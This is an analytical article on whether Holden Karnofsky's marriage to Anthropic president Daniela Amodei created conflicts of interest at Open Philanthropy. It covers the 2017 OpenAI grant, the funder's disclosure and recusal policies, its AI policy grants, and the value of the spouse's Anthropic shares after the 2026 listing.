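# Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president as a conflict of interest at Open Philanthropy

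## The people, the organisations and what counts as a conflict of interest

Holden Karnofsky is an American philanthropy executive turned AI safety researcher. He co-founded Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a major funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, and led it, alone and then jointly, until 2023. In August 2017 he married Daniela Amodei, who in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, and became its president. For roughly two years after that, the person in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants was married to the president of an AI company. A grant for AI safety research or AI policy can easily matter to such a company, even if it receives none of the money. The overlap raises the question of a conflict of interest, which is a private interest that could sway, or appear to sway, how someone does an official job. Judging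 it requires knowing who held which post when, and how far a grant at Open Philanthropy depended on one person's approval.

### Two careers

Karnofsky began his career at Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, and left in 2007 to found GiveWell with a colleague, Elie Hassenfeld. GiveWell researches charities and recommends those it judges most effective. An offshoot, GiveWell Labs, looked for more speculative ways to give and became Open Philanthropy in 2014. When Karnofsky left ten years later, Alexander Berger, by then the chief executive, wrote in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024) that nobody had done more to establish the organisation's "culture, values, voice, and institutional views". Berger also credited him with its turn towards global catastrophic risks and its growth from single-digit millions of dollars a year in grants to many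 hundreds of millions.

From 2017 to 2021 Karnofsky also sat on the board of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in March 2017. After leaving Open Philanthropy, he spent some months at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists him as a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic. He works mainly on designing the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable.

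Daniela Amodei took a less direct route into AI. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic* (Cox, 2026), she earned a degree in English literature, then worked in international development, on a congressional campaign and on Capitol Hill before joining the payments company Stripe as a technical recruiter in 2013. In 2018 she moved to OpenAI, where her brother Dario already worked. She held posts there in research operations, safety and policy, finishing as vice president of safety and policy. In 2021 the siblings and five OpenAI colleagues started Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president.

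Her position at Anthropic carries real control. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, she appears as chairperson of the board as well as president. The filing also sets out a special class of stock, held jointly by the seven founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. (A separate trust elects the majority of the directors.)

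### How Open Philanthropy decides on a grant

Open Philanthropy works more like an adviser with one very large client than a foundation with its own endowment. Its staff find and examine possible grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, fund most of its grantmaking and also cover its running costs. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations. In the November 2025 version of that page, Tuna chairs both of Open Philanthropy's boards, Moskovitz and Berger sit on both, and Karnofsky is on neither.

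A grant passes through three stages. First, a grant investigator, usually the program officer responsible for the field, spends one to three months with the prospective grantee working out the activities, budget and risks. If the case looks strong, the investigator sends a write-up to senior leadership, and together they decide whether to recommend the grant. The body that holds the money, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, then carries out legal checks and formally approves the grant.

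That last stage is legally the decision, but in practice it is close to a formality. Open Philanthropy reported that over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants it had formally recommended went ahead, and that most of the exceptions were dropped at the grantee's request. A private interest at Open Philanthropy would therefore influence a grant earlier, while staff investigate it and leaders decide whether to recommend it.

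In the early years, two people controlled that recommendation. Toner described the process in *Our Grantmaking So Far* in 2016, when she managed the logistics of grantmaking. In the version still on Open Philanthropy's site in April 2024, an investigator needed signoff from "both Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky". A later version replaces the two names with "senior program staff and/or members of the Leadership team", so readers who find only that version won't see how concentrated the authority was.

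Karnofsky and Tuna did not have to study the case for every grant they approved. Under what the organisation called the 50/40/10 rule, added to the post in March 2017, they had to understand and support at least half of each program officer's grants. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% was discretionary and went through a much shorter approval process, with basic checks against harm to Open Philanthropy. Toner argued that having so few decision-makers let expert staff back ideas that a larger group would never have time to understand. That is a reasonable argument for bold philanthropy, but the arrangement also leaves very few people who could stop a leader's private interest from influencing a grant.

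Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, compared three ways for a funder to delegate: judge each project, trust chosen people, or follow fixed criteria and procedures. He preferred trusting people, because he thought procedures discourage the risky, unusual bets that sometimes succeed enormously. But he acknowledged that deference allows decisions "based on e.g. relationships rather than merit", and he listed conflicts of interest among the risks that procedures help to avoid. He was writing about the staff below him, but the worry applies more strongly to his own decisions, since a program officer had two people checking the work and Karnofsky had one co-signatory and the board.

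The arrangement changed in June 2021, when Berger became co-CEO with responsibility for global health, farm animal welfare, criminal justice and scientific research. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would continue to oversee grantmaking on AI risk and pandemics, and that both co-CEOs would report directly to the board. He did not say whether individual AI grants still needed Tuna's signature. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates Anthropic's founding to May 2021. If that is right, the company was only weeks old when the new structure left AI with the co-CEO who had a tie to it. Karnofsky wrote that they divided the work this way because it matched what each man was already doing.

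According to the published account, Karnofsky and Tuna together had the final say on Open Philanthropy's AI grants at the time of the OpenAI grant. From June 2021, Karnofsky was the executive responsible for them and answered to a board. In March 2023 he went on leave and Berger ran the organisation.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

Much of the written guidance on conflicts of interest comes from government. The standard reference is the *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector*, adopted in 2003 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines a conflict of interest as one "between the public duty and private interests of a public official", where those interests could improperly influence the official's work. Karnofsky was not a public official, but ISO (2025), the international standards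 body, makes the same distinctions in guidance for organisations of any kind, including non-profits. Neither text binds a private funder, but both are useful here as standards written without this case in mind.

An actual conflict exists when a private interest could improperly influence a person's current duties. An executive whose spouse is president of Anthropic would have one when deciding on a grant to Anthropic or to a direct competitor. A potential conflict exists when the person has the interest but no current duty it could affect, as when the same executive handles only malaria grants but might one day move to AI. A perceived conflict (the OECD's older term is "apparent") exists when it appears to outsiders that the interest could improperly influence the work, though in fact it could not. For example, the executive might have had no part in a grant, but an outsider who saw only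 the name at the head of the organisation could not know that.

Under the OECD's guidelines, family interests and personal affiliations can create a conflict, as money can, if one could reasonably think them likely to influence the official improperly. Examples include ties to people in the same household. According to the guidelines, negotiating a future job while still in office is also widely regarded as a conflict.

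A person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong, because the term describes the duties and interests they hold at the same time. When an interest has in fact corrupted a decision, the OECD calls it misconduct, abuse of office or, in some cases, corruption. Its training material calls a conflict an integrity risk, to be handled openly partly to protect the official concerned. The marriage therefore does not show that any grant was a bad one, and a conflict could exist even if every grant was good. Managers are supposed to ask whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would think the organisation's integrity was at risk.

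Those facts changed several times between 2017 and 2026. On 27 July 2023, Karnofsky announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he was giving up the co-CEO title to become Director of AI Strategy. The latest change is Anthropic's stock market listing, with trading opening on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

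| Date | Event | Before Anthropic existed? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI | Yes |
| August 2017 | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei marry | Yes |
| 2021 (May, according to the EA Forum) | Amodei and six others found Anthropic | – |
| March 2023 | Karnofsky goes on leave from Open Philanthropy | No |
| July 2023 | Karnofsky's co-CEO role ends; he becomes Director of AI Strategy | No |
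| 29 April 2024 | Karnofsky leaves for the Carnegie Endowment | No |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic | No |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq | No |

The OpenAI grant cannot have been a favour to Anthropic, which was founded four years later. Amodei did not yet work at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant; by Cox's dates, she joined the following year. From then until she left, Karnofsky was a director of the organisation that employed his wife, who later became a vice president there. By the OECD's standard, this was at least a potential conflict of interest, though only in relation to OpenAI, and it was an actual one if the board dealt with anything involving her job.

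The most important years for Anthropic are those between its founding in 2021 and Karnofsky's leave in March 2023, when he oversaw the AI grants. How serious the conflict was depends on how broadly one defines it. Defined narrowly, it arose only when Anthropic or a direct rival stood to receive money. A broader definition includes any grant that could affect the rules for AI companies, the supply of researchers or public attitudes towards the companies, which covers much of an AI safety portfolio. The broader definition seems right for AI policy grants, because their results would affect Anthropic, but it is a stretch for something like a student scholarship. The choice of definition matters because the usual remedies work far better on narrow conflicts than on broad ones.

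### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, and most others depend on it, since nobody can manage an interest they don't know about. It may be internal, to colleagues and the board, or public. Under the OECD's guidelines, internal disclosure is acceptable in many cases, but public disclosure is more appropriate the more senior the person is, and nobody on Open Philanthropy's staff was more senior than Karnofsky. Disclosure lets other people discount a judgement, but it doesn't show them by how much, and it doesn't remove the interest. Under the guidelines, declaring an interest does not in itself resolve the conflict, and further measures have to follow.

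One such measure is independent review, in which somebody without the interest checks the decision or takes it over. A good reviewer can stop a grant that would not stand on its merits, but cannot review what never arrives, such as a proposal that an executive discouraged early on or a critic nobody thought to fund. The reviewer also has to be truly independent, so staff who report to the person under review cannot do the job. Tuna did not report to Karnofsky, so she was a stronger check than any employee. But she was not clearly independent on Anthropic, because the EA Forum lists Moskovitz, her partner in Good Ventures, among the investors in the company's first funding round.

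Recusal, stepping out of the decision altogether, is stronger still where the conflict is occasional. The person does not vote or join the discussion and, if recusal is done properly, does not see the papers. The OECD recommends it for conflicts that are unlikely to recur often. Where a conflict is likely to continue, its guidelines call case-by-case recusal inappropriate and suggest reassigning some of the person's duties instead. That guidance matters for a head of AI grantmaking who is married to the president of an AI company, because if the wide view of the conflict is correct, full recusal would have removed him from much of his job. Recusal also does little about the influence a founder has outside meetings. Berger's tribute describes a man who recruited and trained a generation of the organisation's leaders. Those leaders know what he thinks and whom he is married to, even when he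 is absent.

Divestment, which means selling the asset, fully resolves a purely financial conflict, such as a program officer owning shares in a grantee. It cannot remove a conflict that comes from a marriage or from a spouse's career or reputation. It also works only on assets that the conflicted person can sell, and Open Philanthropy had no power to make a founder of another company give up her shares. For a recurring interest that nobody can sell, the remaining options on the OECD's list are a transfer to duties the interest does not affect or, for a serious conflict that nothing else resolves, resignation.

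## The 2017 OpenAI grant and Open Philanthropy's rules on disclosure and recusal

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant was for general support, so OpenAI, then a non-profit, could spend it as it saw fit. As part of the accompanying partnership, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and took on oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy disclosed his personal ties to OpenAI's staff on the page explaining the grant, which makes this the best-documented case of those ties overlapping with his job.

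### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy took seriously the chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. If that happened, it reasoned, the leading AI labs would have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on risk. It wanted to be close to one of those labs, and judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, a London lab, were the best candidates. A partnership with OpenAI would let it encourage safety work there, make such work more respectable elsewhere, and learn how the field operated. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

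Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant income, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Hoffman wrote more bluntly, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post that readers were debating by early April 2017, that the funder had made its largest grant ever to buy Karnofsky a board seat. The sum was larger than its recent grants to four AI safety groups combined. Hoffman objected that a strong rival to DeepMind made a race towards dangerous AI more likely, and that Karnofsky's time would go to OpenAI instead of to groups working on the long-run problem. His post does not mention any family tie. Whether the grant was wise is a separate question from whether it involved a conflict of interest or whether Open Philanthropy reached the decision properly.

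### What the page disclosed and what it left out

The disclosures come in the fifth section of the page, just before the list of sources. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisory roles deserve as much attention as the engagement. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI was one of the two best-fitting labs "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its technical advisers again while planning the grant. It did not say which advisers it asked. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, two OpenAI employees helped to establish that OpenAI was worth funding. Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and to safety organisations, so the advisers were not its only source. Elsewhere on the page,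 it counted "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. They may well have done so, but some of the ties that created the conflict were therefore also part of the argument for the grant.

Open Philanthropy named neither the grant investigator nor the people who approved the grant. It said only that the investigator had reviewed the grant page but not written it. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page. Toner writes in the current version of her post that senior program staff or members of the leadership team sign off on grants; the older version named Karnofsky and Tuna. Karnofsky could have approved this grant under either version, but nothing on the grant page establishes that he did. He may have recused himself, though Open Philanthropy mentioned no recusal. It told the public who shared a house with its director, so it would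 have had good reason to mention a recusal as well. Its silence therefore suggests that he did not recuse himself, but an internal record could show otherwise.

Good Ventures posted a shorter notice of the same grant. It mentions the board seat and none of the personal ties.

### From public to internal disclosure

Open Philanthropy included relationship disclosures in its public write-ups until August 2017, when it generally stopped doing so. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* instead requires grant investigators to disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them before deciding. Open Philanthropy may still publish a disclosure when it thinks others would learn from it.

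Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few, either because people had already discussed the relationship in public or because the relationship mattered to the basic case for the grant. It kept the OpenAI disclosure, and both reasons could plausibly apply to it.

Open Philanthropy said it made the change because its thinking about what was important to share publicly had evolved, and because some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. The first reason is too general to assess. The second is partly persuasive, since a disclosure about a funder's employee also exposes the other person in the relationship, who may be a junior researcher with no public role. It is less persuasive for the head of the organisation, and the OECD's guidelines favour more public disclosure as seniority rises. Keeping public disclosure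 for senior leaders and dropping it for everyone else would have met most of the privacy concern.

Open Philanthropy also said it did not ban grants involving personal ties because its investigators often have deep connections in their fields, and a ban would have meant passing over some of its best opportunities. That is plausible for a field as small as AI safety was in 2017. Under the system it chose, an investigator discloses a tie and someone more senior weighs it, which depends on the people at the top being free of the conflict. In the OpenAI case, the head of the organisation had the tie, and the policy has no separate procedure for that.

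### The later conflict of interest policy, applied to the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy later published a summary of its internal conflict of interest policy. The summary is undated, but it was online by 29 April 2024, because a copy of the relationship policy archived that day links to it. The internal policy may be considerably older.

Its rules are more detailed than the earlier ones. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, including family, romantic partners, close friends and former employers, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team consults leadership and decides which conflicts require action. The mildest remedy is to tell the other approvers, a stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is for the investigator to leave the investigation. The choice depends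 on how strong the conflict is, whether a suitable alternative reviewer exists, and how great the risk of bias or apparent unfairness seems.

Had these rules applied to the 2017 grant, Karnofsky would certainly have had to disclose. Any sensible reading of the list covers a housemate who was also his fiancée's brother, and it covers Christiano too. There is no sign that the rules applied at the time, so applying them to the grant is only a test of the rules and cannot show that anyone broke them.

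The severity is harder to judge. The summary's examples of a continuing conflict include a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The 2017 tie was weaker, since the person on OpenAI's staff was Karnofsky's future brother-in-law, and he was a researcher, not an executive. Daniela Amodei did not yet work there. Other foundations' rules also leave room for argument about such a tie. The Gates Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2008) counts as family a spouse or domestic partner, parents, siblings, children and any other relative in the same household. A fiancée's brother could count only under the last category, because of the shared house. But the same policy tells employees to consider how a relationship would look to an outsider and to err on the side of transparency.

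An outsider would probably have been uneasy about this grant. It was the largest Open Philanthropy had made, it came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who had the tie, and Tuna was available to judge it without him. Telling the other approvers therefore seems too little, and an independent review looks like the minimum. Whether Karnofsky should have recused himself fully is harder to judge, because much of the proposal concerned how he would spend his own time, and nobody could have planned that without him. But he could have helped design the partnership and then left the approval to Tuna and the board.

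A grant to Anthropic would be much easier to judge. Karnofsky's wife was the company's president from 2021, which matches the summary's example exactly, and probably nothing short of recusal would have satisfied an outsider.

Like the relationship policy, the summary is weak on conflicts involving the most senior staff. Its extra disclosure and review apply to grant investigators. Anyone else with a conflict takes it to the legal team, so employees would have to rule on their own chief executive's conflicts. Open Philanthropy may have sent such cases to its board, but the summary contains no rule requiring that.

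The current version, published under Open Philanthropy's new name as Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, omits the list of examples, including the one about spouses. It adds a passage that generally discourages staff from joining the boards of non-profit grantees, because a director's duty of loyalty to the organisation can conflict with the funder's interests. The policy suggests that staff attend as observers instead, but allows board service under certain conditions. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, the kind of arrangement this version discourages, was central to the 2017 partnership. As a director he owed loyalty to OpenAI, while the funder he led was due to consider, after three years, whether to renew OpenAI's grant.

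### The argument from the promotions

Members of the effective altruism movement have argued about these rules on the EA Forum. One critic said that Open Philanthropy, unlike other large foundations, did not require staff with a conflict to step aside. The relationship disclosure policy, which the critic was quoting, has no recusal rule. The later summary does list recusal as a remedy, though the legal team decides case by case. The contrast with other funders is also smaller than the critic implied. Another commenter checked the rules of the Carnegie and Gates foundations and guidance from the National Council of Nonprofits, and found that all three required disclosure and called for recusal only in some cases. None banned grants to an organisation where a staff member had a personal tie. The commenter would still have preferred a ban, because other funders could fund the work if it was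 good enough.

The critic's main example was the $30 million grant to OpenAI from the organisation Karnofsky led. After the grant, Karnofsky's wife and her brother, the Amodeis, both rose to vice president at OpenAI, and they later left to found Anthropic. Another commenter argued that the promotions were valuable in themselves and probably helped the siblings win over investors. On this account, the grant ended up advancing both their careers.

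The order of events is right, though Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI the year after the grant. But the order shows very little about cause. Dario Amodei was already a prominent safety researcher, and Hoffman cites him as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which predates the grant. An organisation that wanted to take safety seriously had reason both to promote him and to welcome a funder who cared about it too, so a common cause could explain both the grant and the promotion.

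Better evidence would come from inside OpenAI. Board minutes could show whether Karnofsky, as a director, took part in either appointment or left the room. Messages among OpenAI's leaders could show whether anyone considered the funder when they chose. It would also help to know whether colleagues with similar records and no tie to Karnofsky rose as quickly. None of this is public. OpenAI would also have had less reason to please this donor if it could easily have found the money elsewhere. One defender of the grant, who said he had reviewed the communications from the time, thought that without it OpenAI would probably have raised its next round sooner. Critics replied that research of this kind is unpredictable and that extra money pays for extra attempts.

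The conflict of interest does not depend on any of this, since the engagement alone was enough to call for safeguards. Later promotions could show that the interest was worth more than people expected, but not that it swayed the decision. The more careful critics argued only that whether to fund OpenAI was a hard question on which reasonable people differed, and that a private interest can tilt an honest person's judgement on such a question without their noticing. That is plausible and a good argument for having someone else decide, but it gives no way of telling whether this happened with the OpenAI grant.

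### Moskovitz's stake and grants to Anthropic

The same critic pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Another participant replied that the investment had not gone through Open Philanthropy, so calling it a conflict of interest was "a big stretch". The reply is sound as far as Karnofsky is concerned, because Moskovitz was investing his own money and nothing public suggests that Karnofsky made the decision for him.

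The reply is weaker when applied to Open Philanthropy, because the stake also made its main funders a less independent check on Karnofsky. Moskovitz told Politico, for its article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), that any returns would go "entirely" back into philanthropy, and that he had invested to promote safety. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that a $500 million stake has since gone into a non-profit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he made the transfer in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer removes the prospect of personal profit, but the couple's philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic does well, so they keep a much milder interest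 in its success.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy itself ever made a grant to Anthropic. Politico's reporters described the money and people connecting the two organisations in some detail but named no such grant. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen name Anthropic among the developers of "if-then" safety policies, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities. They include this in a list of valuable work, "some but not all" of which Open Philanthropy had funded, but that funding could have gone to the other bodies they name. A grant could be checked for in Open Philanthropy's public database, which Toner says includes almost all of its grants. An investment by Moskovitz or Good Ventures might not appear there.

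### Grants for AI policy

Anthropic could also gain from Open Philanthropy's money without receiving any of it, if grants for policy work led to rules that suited the company. Politico made this charge in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped set up in 2022 and had given nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy also made large grants to think tanks that advise on AI, including $15.5 million to RAND in the spring of 2023. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, later became a trustee of the body that elects Anthropic directors.

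The reporters mentioned the marriage in one of several sentences about ties to Anthropic. Another concerned Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI policy, who then held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. His board seat arguably posed a more direct conflict for policy grants than the marriage did, because AI policy was his own field.

According to the argument that these grants helped Anthropic, fellows who worry about catastrophic risk advise legislators, who then favour licences for advanced AI. Only rich companies could afford to comply, so the leading ones, including Anthropic, would face less competition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement whatever its results, arguing that fellows should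 not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that financial interests motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He also argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers. Many experts disagreed with him, according to the article. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which fits poorly with the theory that the fellows were advancing the company's agenda. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the story for Fortune, described the influence as covert, which seems too strong because Horizon's own website showed where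 fellows worked.

The dates also limit how much can be attributed to the marriage. Berger and Oehlsen trace Open Philanthropy's AI safety work to 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. Its first large grant to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worth $55 million, came before the centre's launch in 2019. Its concern about catastrophic AI risk therefore cannot have begun as a favour to Anthropic. The RAND grants came in April and May 2023, after Karnofsky had gone on leave, though staff may have begun work on them earlier. The charge fits the first Horizon funding better, because he was overseeing AI grants throughout 2022.

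Critics have since made the same charge without relying on the marriage. In 2026, the Washington Examiner based it on Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. It reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's support for the limits some years later is weak evidence that Moskovitz's philanthropy produced them.

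Open Philanthropy's rules were not designed for this kind of conflict. The general definition in its policy summary is broad enough to include a gain for a family member's company, but the summary's examples about grants all involve a tie to the recipient. An investigator considering the Horizon grant could truthfully have declared no tie to Horizon, even though the executive above them was married to the president of a company that Horizon's fellows might help Congress regulate.

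## The family's shares in AI companies and Karnofsky's work on AI policy

Karnofsky's wife owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so the marriage also gave him a financial interest in AI companies. That interest became more important in 2023, when he moved from funding AI policy work to doing it himself. In February he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would explore safety standards under which AI companies would commit not to build or release systems that posed too much risk. Companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later. Anthropic was an obvious candidate to adopt the standards, so he was proposing to help write rules for a company that his wife helped run and partly owned.

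### What he disclosed

By the time of that announcement, Karnofsky had already disclosed the shares in both companies on his blog, Cold Takes. His usual notice mentioned the marriage and said he had "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". In March 2023, a reader asked how much of the equity was legally promised to charity. Karnofsky replied that his wife had made a non-binding pledge of 80% of her Anthropic shares and had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He wrote that she might pledge more if there were "a tangible compelling reason to do so".

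He also said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), a podcast interview from that July, he reminded listeners that he was married to Anthropic's president, "so take that for what it's worth", before praising the idea of a careful AI company.

The written notices were less consistent. One of his posts did not mention the shares at first, because he expected readers to assume that his wife owned a significant amount of Anthropic. He later disclosed them in the post and acknowledged that he should have included the OpenAI shares from the start. He declined to give the exact amount, arguing that readers didn't need it to judge what he wrote. That is mostly fair for Anthropic, since anyone can guess that a co-founder's stake is large, but less fair for OpenAI,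 because a former employee's holding could be almost any size.

### What an 80% pledge leaves

The size of the Anthropic stake became public in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares and had to list its founders' holdings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that Daniela Amodei held 241,408,940 shares, about 1.4% of the company. Investors in Anthropic's last private funding round had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which made her stake worth $14.2 billion. If she gave away 80% of that, or $11.4 billion, she would keep $2.8 billion. The table repeats this calculation at the price of the November stock market listing and at the $2 trillion valuation that Wall Street estimates suggested in October.

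| Basis for the price | Whole stake | 80% pledged | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last private round, $58.90 a share | $14.2 billion | $11.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Stock market listing, $83 a share | $20.0 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Estimated $2 trillion valuation | $28.5 billion | $22.8 billion | $5.7 billion |

These figures are rough and ignore tax and the cost of exercising options. They also change with the share price, which closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each $1 change in the price changes the value of the fifth that she would keep by about $48 million.

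The share count includes about 264,500 options and stock awards belonging to Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic. At $58.90 a share, they were worth at most $15.6 million, or about 0.1% of the total. The founders' pledge covers only their own equity, not his. The size of his wife's OpenAI stake remains private.

A public pledge to give away the shares is a stronger assurance than a private intention, because breaking it would embarrass Anthropic's president, whose company asks for the public's trust. But until she gives the shares away, she owns them, can vote them, and can change her mind.

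The pledge to give away 80% also weakens the financial motive by less than 80%. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, and ignoring other wealth, doubling the share price benefits someone who will keep a fifth of her shares as much as someone who will keep them all, because her fortune doubles either way. A donor who cares about the charities also wants the other four-fifths to be worth more. But a household with $2.8 billion can already buy nearly anything, so personal spending was probably never the strongest part of the interest.

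All seven founders repeated the 80% pledge in the company's filing for its listing. But according to *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's documents describe it as a voluntary intention that the founders can revoke, with no legal obligation. Founders can make it irreversible by giving the shares away, as Dario Amodei has done with 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his total. Those shares are now in donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes). Lichtenberg mentions no such transfer by Amodei's sister, Daniela.

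### Self-regulation and self-deception

The day after Karnofsky announced his leave, the EA Forum user Ofer objected to the plan. Ofer wrote that AI companies can easily end up with self-regulation that mostly serves to look helpful, so that governments leave them alone. Ofer added that conflicts of interest can sway the people who work on such rules, "mostly via biases and self-deception, rather than via conscious reasoning". Ofer also asked how Karnofsky would handle transparency, since Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in 2017 under his leadership.

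Karnofsky replied in March that he planned to be highly transparent. He said that he was only exploring options and giving non-binding advice for now, that his role in the standards might remain advisory, and that he might even decide the conflict ruled out the work altogether. He also argued that much of the advice on standards would come from employees of AI companies, who had a more direct conflict than his and could not sensibly be excluded.

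Karnofsky's lack of formal power was a real but limited safeguard. An adviser can shape a standard without a vote, especially while still on the payroll of one of the field's main funders. The comparison with company employees is right about exclusion but understates the size of his interest. He did not answer to a boss at the company, as employees do, but very few employees had a stake close to a founder's.

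Disclosure also does little to prevent self-deception, because it doesn't help the speaker notice that his judgement is slanted. Listeners who know of the conflict still can't weigh a stricter proposal that he never made. Karnofsky also didn't say how to tell a serious standard from one that is only for show. One test would be whether the standard could ever stop a company from doing something profitable, as judged by people with no stake in the answer.

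Karnofsky has also objected to people inferring his opinions from his marriage. Some assume that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular issue, or approve of someone taking a particular job there, and he wrote that such guesses had been wrong in more than one case. He added that he did not mean to dismiss the conflict or deny that it affected his views. He is right to object, since a conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgement but doesn't reveal what that judgement is. This doesn't refute Ofer's argument, though, because a person can disagree with a company on several issues and still be too lenient towards it overall.

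### Selling the shares

Adam Scholl, another forum user, asked about the money more directly in April 2024, when Karnofsky was leaving for the Carnegie Endowment to write about AI risk. Commenting on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Scholl called the conflict "more alarming" in someone who influences national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was trying to reduce the conflict, for example by turning equity into cash. Karnofsky probably ranked lower, since Anthropic's six other founders hold nearly identical stakes and the largest individual shareholders of Nvidia and Google had far more to lose, but Scholl's objection doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

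Karnofsky answered that his wife had no current plan to sell her whole stake, though she might sell or donate all of it one day, and that the decision was hers. He said the shares carried important voting rights, so giving up all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed. He added that selling would make little difference to his conflict, real or perceived, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to a company's president, "equity or no".

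The decision about the shares was indeed his wife's, and that settles what Karnofsky could do about them, but which work he should take on is a separate question, because that was up to him.

The point about voting rights was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now, because Anthropic has since separated the founders' control from their wealth. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share, which has no economic rights. A company they own holds the share, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this is enough to fill three of the seven board seats, while the separate trust fills the other four. If Daniela Amodei sold most of her ordinary shares, the founders would keep their majority and she would keep her say in how they use it.

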